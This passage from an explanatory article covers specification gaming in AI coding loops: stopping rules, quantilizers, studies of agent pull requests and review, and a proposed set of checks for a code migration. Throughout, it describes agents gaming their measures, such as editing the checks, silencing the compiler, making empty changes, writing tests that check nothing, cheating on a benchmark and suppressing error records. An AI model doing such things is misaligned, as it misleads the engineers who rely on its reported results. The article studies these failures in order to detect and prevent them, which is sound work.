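The proof shows whether the results are the same, but speed still has to be measured. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which one of two identical programs appeared 1.12 times as fast as the other on average, only because timings varied. They repeated their own measurements to reduce this error, but the small speed-ups are still less certain than the proofs. Function speed was also a poor proxy for application speed, because the agents often sped up functions that took little of the application's running time.

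The proofs leave out several other things people may care about:

- They don't show that the original function was right. A wrong calculation stays wrong, only faster.
- They don't cover functions that read files or use a network, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do.
- They compare the new code with the Lean port, and the ports didn't fully match the original programs.
- They say nothing about whether anyone can read the new code.

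The optimised applications ran at about 15% of the speed of the originals in C, C++, Go or Rust. In nearly every scenario, a company that wanted faster software would have done better to keep the original.

Pohle's AgenticTyper checks behaviour by comparing the generated JavaScript, so it accepts only changes that disappear when the types are removed. For refactoring, a proof that the old and new procedures behave the same would be a stronger check. It wouldn't suit HumanLayer's aim, though, because an equivalent procedure would handle errors as badly as the old one. The team could require the same behaviour only for requests that succeed, and separately test how the new procedure handles failures.

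### Stopping before the score peaks

Better checks don't change how strongly a loop optimizes its measure, so a loop that raises a score also needs a rule for when to stop.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a rule for simple simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent moves across. They made proxies by blending a true reward with a random one, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward reached a peak and then fell, though that figure includes even tiny drops.

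They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A reward then corresponds to a direction, and the policy's reward rises fastest when the point moves that way. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the next training step and the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the step is at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward's direction. It can't lower the true reward as long as

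φ + θ ≤ 90°.

Training can start by moving straight towards a higher proxy score, with φ at zero. When it reaches the limit of what the agent can do, it has to turn, and φ grows. The proxy gain from a step of fixed length is proportional to cos φ, so the condition means that training should stop once a step gains less than sin θ times the largest gain possible for a step of that length. This threshold is half the largest possible gain if the angle between the rewards is at most 30°, and 87% of it if the angle may be as large as 60°.

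The guarantee requires a finite number of situations and actions and, most importantly, a correct upper limit for θ. If the true angle is larger than this limit, the rule may stop too late. Because the rule is based on the worst true reward that the angle allows, it will also sometimes miss real improvements.

Nobody knows the angle between a code score and how easy the code is to modify. A team could still apply the idea loosely by stopping the loop when the gain per changed line falls far below its early level. In the NanoClaw experiment, this rule would probably have prevented the copying, which improved the score far less per round than splitting the long functions had. But it could also have prevented the agent from deleting dead code, which improved the score even less.

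### Choosing a good candidate instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different limit called a quantilizer in 2016. It starts from a process people consider reasonably safe, such as asking an agent for an ordinary attempt. It ranks the possible results by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

If the ordinary process produces a particular result with probability *p*, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most *p*/*q*. Its average harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the ordinary process, as long as harm is never negative. This bound holds even if the team doesn't know what the harm is or how to measure it.

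In Wahi's example, one bad output had the highest proxy score but appeared in only one of every 200 attempts. A loop that makes 100 attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick that output 39% of the time. If the loop picks at random from the top ten instead, it will pick that output 5% of the time.

This fails if ordinary attempts are often bad. If an agent games the check in 30% of attempts and those attempts get the highest scores, they may fill the whole top tenth. Even a 5% risk per choice would leave a migration of 150 procedures with about seven or eight bad results. Making 100 attempts at each procedure would also be expensive.

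Retrying until a change passes works like a quantilizer in which *q* is the pass rate. In the earlier example with easy and hard procedures, 12% of attempts at the hard ones passed and 10% were empty changes, so five in six passing changes were empty. A very low pass rate is a reason to stop retrying and ask a person.

The table adds a limit of three attempts to that example.

| Expected result | One attempt each | Up to three attempts | Retry until zero |
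|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine improvements | 51 | 81 | 92 |
| Empty changes | 15 | 29 | 58 |
| Left for people | 84 | 40 | 0 |

A loop limited to three attempts per procedure gets 88% of the improvements it could get by retrying until the count reaches zero, and makes half as many empty changes. About 34 of the 40 procedures left for people are hard ones, where an engineer's time is probably most useful. The limit must cover all attempts on a procedure across runs, because a loop that starts afresh every night would otherwise retry it indefinitely. The agent also needs a way to report that it couldn't do the work. In *ImpossibleBench*, this option greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models.

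### What people do with agents' refactorings

Meta has tried a refactoring loop with human review on a much larger scale. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports nine months of data on RACER, which finds code to improve, such as overly complex functions and dead code. An agent revises a complex function until its complexity score improves or the agent fails. Automated checks and an AI reviewer assess the change, and an engineer then accepts, edits or rejects it.

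Engineers made no edits to 35% of the RACER changes they accepted. An unedited change took 4% of the working time that engineers spent on an ordinary change they wrote themselves, an edited one took 34%, and a manual code improvement took 76%. Mockus and colleagues estimate that RACER saved several hundred engineers' worth of work over four months, after subtracting the work of building it but not the cost of running the models.

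Good changes could produce a figure of 4%, but so could engineers approving changes without reading them. The study therefore also compared how long later changes took in files that RACER had refactored and in files that people had refactored.

After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience with the files, the time per change fell by about 18% in files that people had refactored and 22% in files that RACER had refactored. RACER was working towards a complexity score, but the researchers judged the result by how much effort later changes took, which is much closer to the aim of refactoring.

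This is the best evidence here that a refactoring loop can improve what its measure is meant to track. However, the study did not compare the refactored files with files that nobody refactored, so something else could have caused the whole drop. RACER may also have chosen files that were easier to improve, and the follow-up lasted only two months. Mockus and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a larger benefit from RACER, not as proof of one.

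In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects between February and April 2025. They compared these with 567 pull requests that the same people had written without Claude Code.

| | Made with Claude Code | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without revision | 54.9% of those merged | 58.5% of those merged |
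| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| More than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |

When people revised Claude Code's work before merging it, 47.7% of the revisions included bug fixes, so revising caught real faults. The rejections are less informative, because projects gave no reason for 64% of them. Contributors also chose which of the agent's changes to submit, so these rates are weak evidence about a loop that submits everything. Claude Code was new at the time, and current versions may do better.

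In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied who reviews agents' pull requests, using 33,596 from the popular projects in the much larger AIDev collection. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and 23% had comments only from other AI agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

Whether people visibly take part in a pull request seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a human wrote it. In projects with both kinds, people visibly took part in 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of humans'. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% of those on humans' pull requests.

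A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a comment, so the true share of human review must be higher. But a team can't assume that a merged change was reviewed, or use the number of comments to measure how well people checked the code.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read

Mockus and colleagues describe a "wall of diffs", in which the system produces more changes than engineers can review. Meta's responses include sending changes to suitable reviewers based partly on how many reviews each person already has, and giving people credit for reviewing. Credit based on the number of reviews could create another case of Goodhart's law, since the quickest way to earn it is to approve changes without reading them.

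To illustrate the trade-off between review speed and thoroughness, suppose a team has one hour a day to review an agent's changes, 10% of which are bad. Reviewers catch 80% of the bad changes when they spend ten minutes on each review, but only 30% when they spend two. The loop replaces every rejected change until the team has merged 150 changes.

| Time per change | Changes reviewed a day | Days to merge 150 | Bad changes merged |
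|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 5 | 11 |

Quick reviews make sense if a bad change is easy to find and undo later, but not if it could corrupt customers' invoices. HumanLayer's limit of one open pull request keeps the loop from running ahead of its reviewers, but they could still approve a change within seconds to clear the way for the next one.

Small pull requests help because people can read them, but a series of small changes can do damage that isn't visible in any one of them. Each copied function in NanoClaw might have looked harmless in a daily review, so reviewers also need to look at the whole codebase from time to time. The dashboard's author asked an AI to review its overall structure and found three nearly identical files for handling requests, which checks on individual files hadn't caught. A second run of the same review found a problem that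 the first had missed.

A team can get an independent estimate of quality by carefully reviewing a random sample of changes instead of all of them. If 15 of 150 migrated procedures were bad, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The sample has to come from the finished work, and the agent shouldn't know which procedures are in it.

### A redesigned sensor for HumanLayer's migration

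The loop can keep using the search rule to choose the next procedure. Mistele said the migration was meant to improve error handling and instrumentation, so the checks for whether the work is finished should cover both. Nobody has tested this proposed design.

| Signal | Source | Shortcut it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures in the old form | search rule | leaving a procedure unmigrated |
| All registered procedures | running server | deleting a procedure or declaring it in a form the rule misses |
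| Files read by the scan | scan log | moving or excluding code that the rule should search |
| Edits to rules, baselines and tests | version control | changing the sensor instead of the code |
| Suppressions, casts and uses of "any" | separate search | silencing the compiler |
| Procedures with specific errors in their type | compiler | translating line for line with one catch-all |
| Cause recorded after a simulated failure | hidden test | listing errors that the code never returns |
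| Surviving mutants in error handling | mutation testing tool | writing tests that run the code but check nothing |
| Share of real failures with a recorded cause | Sentry and the calling programs | handling only the simulated failures |
| Random sample of finished procedures | engineer | tricks that nobody anticipated |

For the simulated failures, a test could disconnect the database and request an invoice, then reconnect it and ask for a customer who doesn't exist. The logs should show a different cause each time. A procedure that returns "something went wrong" and records nothing would fail the test, even if its code looks modern. If the agent sees the results and tries again, the team should hold back a few other failures for the final check.

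Better instrumentation can raise the number of errors recorded in Sentry even when fewer requests fail. Suppose 100 requests fail in a month and the old code records the cause of 20. After the migration, 90 fail and the new code records the cause of 81. The number of recorded errors has roughly quadrupled, but the share of failures with a known cause has risen from 20% to 90%. An agent rewarded for fewer recorded errors could stop recording them. The team needs a separate count of failed requests, for instance from the programs that make the calls, because Sentry can't report a failure it never received.

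Some of these signals, such as an edit to the search rule or a drop in the number of registered procedures, should block a change automatically. Others need a person's judgement, because a new cast may be correct and a procedure that can't fail has no errors to list. The engineer who approves an exception can record the procedure's name and the reason in a file that the agent can't edit.

Running all ten checks might be too much work for 150 procedures. The team could sensibly start with the list of registered procedures, the count of specific errors and the simulated failures, because together they would expose all 42 procedures that the original rule missed in the invented migration. Mutation testing could wait until the team also relies on agents to write the tests.
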